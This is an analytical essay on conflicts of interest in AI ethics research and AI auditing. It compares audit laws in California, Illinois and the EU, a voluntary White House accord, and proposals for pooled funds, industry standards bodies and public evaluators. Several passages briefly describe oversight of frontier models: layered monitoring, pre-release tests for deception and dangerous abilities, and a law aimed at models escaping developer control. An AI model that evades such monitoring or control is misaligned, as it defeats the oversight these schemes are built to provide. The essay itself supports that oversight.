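Defenders reply that a tie is not proof of bias. Bosten and Kleinberg agree, and define a conflict of interest as something a researcher can have without acting on it. None of these counts shows that a funded ethicist reached a different conclusion than she would have without the money. Such evidence exists in medicine, where company-funded trials tend to favour the company's product, but ethics papers rarely have an outcome as easy to score as a drug trial's.

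Researchers with industry ties have also published work that the industry disliked. Gebru worked at Google when she helped to write her paper. Kate Crawford was at Microsoft Research in 2013 when she published an early warning about hidden biases in big data. Phan and colleagues, who are critical of the industry, accept that its support has "unquestionably" enabled a great deal of good independent scholarship. A critic who had accused companies of co-opting computer scientists conceded in VentureBeat's *How to create space for ethics in AI* (2020) that she had overlooked how hard some of those scientists pushed back from inside.

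These examples show that money doesn't buy everyone, but the more careful critics don't claim that it does. In the calculation about the 100 researchers, the balance of the literature shifts even though half of them remain free to find harm and some may become famous for it.

Public money influences research too. Phan and colleagues complain that Australia's government grants favour work that can be sold, and that politicians sometimes interfere with them. Their own book began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from a largely government-funded academy, and they admit they knew AI ethics was "eminently fundable". Public and private money can also be hard to separate, as when Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly funded a $20 million programme on fairness in AI.

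This reply works well against the view that public funding is neutral, but it is a weaker defence of company funding, because a research council doesn't usually sell the product under study. But an ethicist who studies a government's own welfare algorithm on a government grant is in much the same position as one who studies Facebook with Facebook's money.

Cutting all ties with industry would also have drawbacks. Experts interviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the neutrality of industry research but valued companies' data and talent, and one thought that companies doing risky research should become more academic. The Abdallas want financial independence for anyone who claims to study technology's effects on society, and suggest moving AI ethics out of computer science departments. That move might protect ethicists from donors, but it would separate them from the people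 who can explain how the systems work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) reject complete separation from industry, and ask journals to enforce disclosure and require independent ethical review of companies' experiments on people.

### Researchers who sell audits

Most of this criticism is about grants, gifts and jobs. A researcher who sells audits has a contract instead, which makes some of the problems worse and removes others.

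| Influence | Researcher who takes a company's grant | Researcher who sells audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Drifts towards what the company might fund next | The client negotiates the scope directly |
| Data and publication | A problem if the work needs the company's data or staff | Nearly always a problem, because the auditor needs access and the client usually keeps the report |
| Careers | Money and data lead to better posts and influence over journals | A reputation for being easy to work with may bring in clients |
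| Self-censorship | Mostly about the funder | About every company that might become a client |
| The university's name | The company gains credit even if the research never touches its products | The company gains credit for a particular product |

A company can use a grant or gift to draw attention away from its own systems, for example by funding a study of its users' habits, as Facebook could. It can't use an audit this way, because the auditor has to examine some part of the client's system, however narrow the scope. A gift can also improve a company's reputation without anyone examining what it sells. An audit at least produces a definite claim, such as an impact ratio of 0.85, which other people can dispute if they get to see it.

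Some industry grants pay for audits of the funder. Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, paid for its audit through a grant to Northeastern University, and Young and colleagues treat the resulting FAccT paper as research with a conflict of interest. Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, and the company's chief executive was listed last, a position computer scientists often reserve for the senior researcher. The contract protected the academics' right to publish, but they had agreed to test only against criteria the company gave them. When FAccT accepted the paper, pymetrics gained the conference's endorsement as well as the university's.

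## The case for a regulated audit profession, and the laws that have begun one

People who want to regulate AI auditors accept much of what the critics say about money, but they consider client payment tolerable if auditors need a licence, work to published standards, open their files to inspectors, and face fines, lawsuits or the loss of the licence for bad work. Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and investors still find most audited accounts worth reading.

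Suppose the vendor of the bank's credit model presses its auditor to pool applicants from several banks, which would hide a gap between men and women at one of them. A standard requiring separate figures for each bank would give the auditor a reason to refuse. An inspector who later checked the file could see whether the auditor had refused, and an auditor that could lose its licence might worry more about the inspector than about winning the vendor's next contract.

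AI auditors have less experience of inspection than of any other part of professional regulation. The board that Congress set up after Enron inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its staff review the working papers from selected finished audits, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Outside a few accreditation schemes, nobody inspects AI audits in a similar way.

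### What auditors and researchers asked for

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) set out an early version of this view in *Who Audits the Auditors?* They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations working on algorithm audits or in directly related areas, surveyed 152 of the people, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found the practice so loosely defined that outsiders could hardly check a company's claim that its product had been audited.

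They made six recommendations, starting with compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards. They also wanted companies to tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, disclose the main findings of audits so that other experts can review them, take account of harms that have actually happened, and involve the people a system is most likely to hurt. Their last recommendation was accreditation of auditors, which they raised only as a possibility. In that order, a regulator would decide what an audit has to establish before deciding who is fit to carry one out, whereas the American laws of 2026 mostly began with who is fit to audit.

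Auditors stand to gain from compulsory audits, so their support is weak evidence that the public needs them. Their support for disclosure for peer review is stronger evidence, because it would expose their own work to their rivals.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) examines what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, ran the project with the Center for Democracy & Technology. The researchers interviewed 15 people who audited or evaluated AI systems, worked on technical standards, or trained and certified others. The interviewees agreed that a professional needs technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should issue the certificates.

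They also disagreed about standards. Some wanted them for consistency, while others had found that standards narrow the work. If a standard for credit models required only impact ratios, every auditor would report them, and a client could reasonably decline to pay for anything else.

The seven recommendations in *Going pro?* are mostly about skills:

1. Practitioners should work out which skills every auditor needs and which belong to a specialism such as finance.
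2. Certification should come in separate tracks for the different specialisms.
3. Governments should support training.
4. Standards bodies should write both general standards and ones for particular systems and uses.
5. The profession should serve companies that use AI as well as those that build it.
6. Training and standards should show clients how assurance helps their business as well as how it holds them to account.
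7. The industry should build an ethical culture of its own.

None of these would let anybody inspect an auditor's files, punish a bad audit or change who pays. The researchers were writing in mid-2025, when governments in Britain and the United States were moving away from regulation, and the sixth recommendation is an open attempt to manage without regulation. That was realistic, but auditors would have to recruit clients by promising to be good for revenue, which is close to what worries critics of paid audits.

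An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, is stricter. Published in July 2025, it applies to the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI. It builds on older rules for certifiers of every kind of management system, which bar them from selling advice on management systems and require them to return every year while a certificate is in force. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, so this is about as close to inspection as the field gets. But the certificate covers how a company is run, so a vendor with excellent procedures could legitimately earn one and still sell a credit model with an impact ratio of 0.75.

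### California's designation scheme

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text of one, which lets the state designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what they must show, and on what grounds they can lose the designation. The possible grounds include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

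Under the law, an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Its operations and management must be independent of the company, and it must make sure that its financial relationships don't affect its judgement.

The ban on contingent fees is worth having, but a vendor can easily obey it and still reward a favourable report. Few vendors would write a bonus for passing into a contract, and a vendor breaks no rule by rehiring only auditors whose reports it liked. The market-rate clause should stop a vendor from overpaying a friendly auditor, but the market rate may be hard to establish because audit firms seldom publish their prices.

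The law expressly does not require audits, so nobody has to hire an IVO. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit carried out to a recognised standard as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence. This small incentive might lead a company that expects lawsuits to pay for an audit.

An analysis for a committee of the California Assembly describes a more ambitious earlier version of the bill, which would have created a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level for obeying the law and an advanced level for best practice. In the enacted version, the agency looks for existing standards and consults working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state will therefore judge auditors without having set its own standards for the AI systems they assess.

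### California's registry of auditors

The companion law, AB 1405, governs conduct. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029 without joining a public registry. An audit is covered if it checks the controls or processes that a company needs to comply with state law. This presumably excludes a voluntary ethics review like AstraZeneca's and a journalist's test of a bank's lending from outside the bank.

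Four of its rules concern independence:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie by itself.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
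- A person working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while the audit lasts.
- An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

These rules would cover several of the ties in the credit-scoring case. If the auditor's consulting arm had designed the vendor's fairness test, the auditor couldn't take the job. A lead auditor married to the vendor's head of sales would probably have to step aside too. It's less clear whether the rules would disqualify an auditor that earns a third of its income from the vendor, because all of that income might be reasonable audit fees.

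Holistic AI's practice of proposing fixes and then approving them is another borderline case. The law requires an auditor to describe, where appropriate, measures to correct each fault it finds, but forbids it to audit what it materially designed. A lot of paid work falls between telling a vendor to narrow the gap between men and women, which is surely advice, and writing the new training objective that narrows it, which is surely design.

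The rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit became weaker before the bill passed. An earlier draft would have barred an auditor from joining the company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The enacted version lets an auditor start discussing a job with the company within days of signing the report, and everyone involved can anticipate this during the audit.

A registered auditor must write a report that covers the scope, the results, and anything it couldn't examine, including material gaps in the evidence or access it received. This disclosure partly serves the purpose of the grade that Kim and colleagues proposed for audits with inadequate access. But the report goes to the auditee, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state or publish it. A rejected borrower will therefore rarely know enough to complain about the auditor.

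Complaints matter because the agency investigates reports of misconduct but has no duty to make routine inspections. The most useful complaints will probably come from an auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the registry after a chance to put things right, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

Under the law, licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules count as meeting the requirements on independence and the contents of reports, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplicating rules that already work tolerably well, but it also gives accountancy firms an advantage over university spin-outs, which have to satisfy a new regulator.

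Fees could widen that advantage. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme. The agency may set registration fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 200 auditors registered and their fees covered $5 million equally, each would pay $25,000 a year. A consultancy with 15 people would find that much harder to afford than KPMG would.

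### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois requires the audits that California leaves optional. Its SB 315 passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). It targets catastrophic risks, in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to damage above $1 billion, for example by helping somebody build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. It does not cover ordinary bias in a bank's credit model.

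The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party to audit it every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The Act defines the auditor's independence mainly in financial terms. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make any payment depend on the audit's results.

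The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares would count, but it's unclear whether a large consulting contract would. The audit clause doesn't bar auditors who helped design the controls under review, limit how many years an auditor can stay, or address job offers. But the auditor must list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, so readers may at least learn of ties that the Act permits.

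The Act gives auditors a strong right of access, covering all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. A developer that withheld documents to intimidate its auditor would be breaking the law, whereas under a voluntary arrangement it would only be ending the arrangement. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. Those restrictions may be sensible for weapons research, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend an unwelcome finding a year later.

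The auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's own published plan for catastrophic risks. The Act lists the topics the plan must address, such as the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, but the developer chooses that level. A company with a demanding plan could therefore fail its audit while a less careful company passes with a vague one. The duty to tell the state about a serious safety incident within 72 hours is in a different section, so the required audit doesn't cover it.

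Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

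DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version of an audit report. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit, but would need grounds to sue, which might appear only in the redacted passages.

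Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalties apply to developers that skip the audit or fail to publish it. Auditors need no licence, so a careless auditor cannot lose one.

### Virginia's study and a federal draft

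A Virginia bill, as introduced, would have let auditors apply to a state technology agency for a licence, with an advisory board to help oversee them, according to VPAP's *Virginia Information Technologies Agency; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations* (2026). The legislature passed a study instead. HB 797 (Virginia General Assembly, *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science*, 2026) gave the commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for independent verification organizations was feasible. The commission had to examine licensing only if it recommended such a framework. It also had to consider whether anyone can measure the risks of AI systems, which the state should find out before it licenses auditors to do so.

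DLA Piper also describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of a federal bill from one Republican and one Democrat in Congress. The draft has no legal force. If enacted, it would have the federal government license and oversee IVOs, and require large frontier developers to hire them. This would combine Illinois's compulsory audits with California's vetting of auditors.

### The European rules

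The European Union made audits compulsory before any American state did. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year at their own expense. Holistic AI audited Wikipedia under this article.

The article's rules on independence go further than those in California or Illinois. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. That promise makes it harder to use the audit to win a consulting contract. An auditor also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, a limit Sarbanes-Oxley does not place on audit firms. As in Illinois and under SB 813, the fee may not depend on the result.

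The platform has to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and may not try to influence the audit unduly. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The platform can cut confidential material from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $30 million, thirty times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

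These are the most developed rules in force, but rules about an auditor's ties can't supply the common criteria that Brown noted were missing from the first audits.

The EU's AI Act relies much less on outsiders. It classes credit scoring as high-risk, but the vendor of a credit model can check its own compliance. The Act requires outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. A notified body must be independent of the developer, may not consult for it, and must carry liability insurance. The rules for these bodies began to apply in August 2025, before the technical standards they were meant to use were ready. That November the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, to allow time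 to finish the standards.

### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred promises to laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

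The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without saying who is qualified to do them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope, and show customers a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' work.

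Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would benefit if companies came to expect accreditation. But the accord is one page long apart from the signatures, so her complaint is easy to check, and a reader without her interests would find the same gap. From 2028, the Illinois law will fill a small part of that gap by barring the signatories it covers from hiring an auditor they have invested in.

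### California's proposals for outside evaluators

Two weeks after signing his two laws, Newsom appointed four experts to advise on going further. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) names them as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. One proposal before them would require frontier AI companies to embed independent third parties, who would verify the companies' safety frameworks and evaluations. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, adds that the group would consider standards for an adequate audit. That September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

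The state published its recommendations on 18 November. They would require independent safety testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They would also set baseline safety standards for all AI developers and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. An evaluator can't test an unfinished model from outside, so testing during training would probably require nearly the same working access as an embedded evaluator has.

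These are proposals, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. If the legislature adopts them, California, which now compels no audits, will require outside checks throughout a model's life. It will then need many qualified auditors before its registry can list them.

### Licensing auditors before standards exist

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". Its witness told legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, which gives it a reason to want a delay, but its argument is serious. If nobody has agreed what a good audit is, a licence can't show that its holder does good audits, though it can still persuade customers that somebody has checked.

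The text of AB 1405 gives this worry some support. Auditors have to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may be few. Two registered auditors could follow the rules yet group applicants differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same hiring tool. Each would have to display its state registration number in all its advertising. The agency must publish a statement on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but fewer customers will see that statement than the advertising.

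Supporters reply that standards develop through practice, and that someone has to be answerable in the meantime. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which backed AB 1405, told the same hearing that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and called the bill "a good first step". Supporters also stressed that the bill makes auditors accountable without requiring anyone to buy an audit.

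The history of accountancy supports both sides of the argument. New York created the title of certified public accountant in 1896, decades before the profession had formal auditing standards. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company with audited accounts, had invented roughly $20 million of its $87 million in assets, including stock in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. Auditors didn't normally check that stock existed. The profession made this a normal part of an audit the following year, and it could act quickly because it already had members, committees and a reputation to protect. But by then investors had relied on licensed auditors for more than forty years without that check.

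The reply works best for a plain registry like the one in AB 1405, which requires auditors to disclose the standards they use and the basis for their claims about their methods. That information would help anyone trying to write a common standard. The reply works less well for SB 813, because the title "independent verification organisation" sounds like a judgement of quality and an AI company will use it as one. The Illinois audit is a harder case because its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have but evaluators of frontier models are only beginning to write. AEF-1 is an early attempt. The evaluators have until 2028, and if they aren't ready, the first reports may show little more than that each company kept the promises it chose to make.

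### Safeguards in the four audit laws

| Safeguard | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audit | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers | Yearly, for the largest platforms and search engines |
| Payment by the auditee | Allowed at market rates | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed | Required |
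| Contingent fees | Banned | No express ban | Banned | Banned |
| Financial ties | Auditor must manage them | Banned if likely to impair independence | Banned in both directions | Banned if they create a conflict of interest |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned | No specific rule | No related services for 12 months before or after |
| Jobs with the auditee | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit; 12-month gap for former staff | No specific rule | No specific rule |
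| Rotation of auditors | None | None | None | After ten years in a row |
| Who receives the full report | No rule | The auditee | The auditee; the state gets a redacted copy | The auditee and its regulators |
| What a bad auditor can lose | Its designation | Its registration | No licence to lose | No licence to lose |

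## The case for taking choice and payment away from the audited company

Suppose the vendor of the bank's credit model hires a registered auditor, declares every tie between them and pays a fixed fee. The auditor honestly reports that the model fails, and the next year the vendor hires somebody else. The vendor has broken no rule, and the first auditor knew beforehand that this might happen. People who hold the most demanding of the four views conclude that disclosure and licensing leave in place the auditor's main incentive, which is to keep the client. They want someone other than the auditee to choose and pay the auditor. The laws in California, Illinois and the EU all let the auditee choose.

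There are several ways to take it away, and they give different people power over the work.

| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | The company | The company | The company | The company, by not renewing |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Companies, through a levy | The company | The fund, or a company that stops contributing |
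| Industry standards body | The body | Mostly the industry | The company, until testing becomes compulsory | The body, or a company that withdraws while it still can |
| Public evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | The company, unless a law compels it | The government, or a company that refuses access |
| Uncommissioned audit | The auditors themselves | A university, newspaper or charity | Nobody, so they use what the public can reach | The auditors, or a company that blocks or sues them |

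Companies still control access in most of these designs, and the hope of future access can influence an evaluator much as a fee does. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's rules on independence, partly for this reason. He describes a hypothetical evaluator who fears he won't be invited to the next evaluation unless his report is glowing. The evaluator is funded by a charity, but the company has sought investment from the charity's founder.

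### A pooled fund

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want AI companies to do something similar before their first disaster. Companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors.

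Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which covers things like data centres and chips:

levy = 0.0005 × capital spending

Under the levy, a company that spends $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare these sums to the fees that large American companies pay their financial auditors. The larger payment would be more than three times the UK government's £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The levy would grow with the industry, and a company would owe the same amount whatever its last audit found.

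Capital spending is awkward to tax, though, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may do little capital spending itself. It would pay very little unless the fund also counted rent.

A harder problem is who would govern the fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose an independent non-profit that takes advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool their money. The Meridian Institute once ran the smaller AI Safety Fund this way. But they don't specify who would appoint the non-profit's board, and they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. The Forum's members are the companies that would be audited, and the Forum has already argued that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary.

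A pooled fund can also depend heavily on one company. If three companies that spend $100 billion, $60 billion and $19 billion each contribute 0.05% of that, they pay $50 million, $30 million and $9.5 million, and the largest provides 56% of the budget. If that company can leave whenever it likes, the fund's managers have good reason to keep it happy.

The plan would partly protect against this by rotating assessors after a set period, giving them a protected channel to report attempted interference, and sanctioning companies that retaliate. An assessor would also have much less to fear from one angry company than under an ordinary contract. But a company can leave a voluntary fund rather than accept a sanction. The compulsory levy that funds the American audit regulator avoids this problem, but copying it would require a law.

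The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms, collect a fee from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit, with direct government oversight of the firms. Central payment and assignment have been tried elsewhere, notably in an experiment with pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat. But the fee would be opt-in, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out. If most of the company's rivals had joined, an insurer or a big customer might still learn something from its absence.

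### A standards body modelled on the brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. The industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

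The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with it for up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and federal agencies and national laboratories would help on national security. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

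Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would have to hire scarce experts and pay for large amounts of computing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would help to design the early tests, which would give them a good deal of influence even if somebody else assessed the results. The body would later write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

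According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a stricter option, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day.

The government seemed interested in the FINRA model at first. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on it (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against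 the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies had decided to go ahead without the planned federal overseer, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They had tentatively named the planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would write rules on pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. As of that month, nobody had set out what the authority could do to a company that ignored its rules.

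All three companies also promised an independent external auditor when they signed the White House accord, but the accord doesn't give anyone else the job of choosing one. Trump described the result as "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

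Dropping federal oversight removes much of what makes FINRA a useful model. A brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, which must answer to the Commission. An AI company could leave a voluntary authority just before an inconvenient test. Its founders could also write standards that suit themselves and burden competitors trying to catch up. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology has warned of such "regulatory moats."

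Hassabis's plan partly answers the worry about protecting incumbents from competition, because it exempts models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. His better argument is that the people who understand these models mostly work in the industry, and that a well-funded private body could revise the tests every quarter, which matters because they go out of date within months. That is a good reason to use the industry's money and staff, but it doesn't explain why the government should have no say over the result.

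### Public evaluators

A government can employ the testers itself. The UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and taxpayers fund it. Its staff don't need to win a contract from OpenAI to get paid, and a company can't replace them with more lenient testers.

The UK's AI Safety Institute began without legal power to demand models, so it had to rely on what companies would share. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had yet to let it test models before release. By December, it and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Voluntary access can work, but a company embarrassed by the institute's findings may provide its next model late, leaving less time for testing.

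Defenders can reply that a state has more bargaining power than a private auditor. Its experts have classified knowledge about weapons that a company's staff may lack, which is presumably why Hassabis wants the national laboratories involved. The state can also pass a law if companies stop cooperating.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, with access through the company's programming interface and other technical means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules that spelled out this access in April. Under the draft, evaluators could examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), inspect the systems it runs on, and get every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Examining the weights can reveal dangers that testers would miss if they could only send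 the model questions. The institute also thought that clear rules would prevent long court fights over what the Commission may see. If the final rules keep these powers, the company will no longer decide how much access the evaluator gets.

Compulsory access makes it matter more who controls the government. *Check Before Launch*, by Third Way, an American think tank that supports mandatory vetting, examines the export restrictions that the Trump administration placed on an Anthropic model in 2026. The administration later lifted them without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe. Third Way asks whether officials were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Department of War, and warns that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models onto the market.

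The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It therefore prefers private auditors under government supervision to an agency that does all the testing. This would spread power more widely, but a president who can pressure a testing agency can presumably also pressure one that assigns the auditors.

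### Audits that nobody commissioned

*Gender Shades*, the most famous AI audit, had no client. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and published the results in 2018. The programs got at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men wrong, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

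Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, and added two companies that the first audit hadn't covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

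All three companies named in the first audit had released much-improved versions, and all three did better than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. This is fairly good evidence that bad publicity gets companies to improve. It isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, and the named companies may already have been working on the problem. They also knew what the test looked like by the second audit, so a better score didn't guarantee an equal improvement on other photographs.

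The three companies could not narrow the scope, edit the report or hire a more lenient auditor. The audit was not fully independent, since Gebru's listed employer was Microsoft Research. But the method depended on a product that anyone could try. To test the bank's credit model the same way, an outsider would have to submit invented loan applications, which the bank might call fraud. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased frontier model this way at all.

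In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation to find ways to help such outsiders. They favoured a national incident-reporting system, so that auditors would know where to look, and an oversight board that could vet auditors. They also thought that auditors needed access to systems and that a bad audit had to lead to action. Vetting would slightly limit outsiders' freedom, since a board could turn away a difficult critic, but a company would find it harder to dismiss a vetted auditor's request as an attack.

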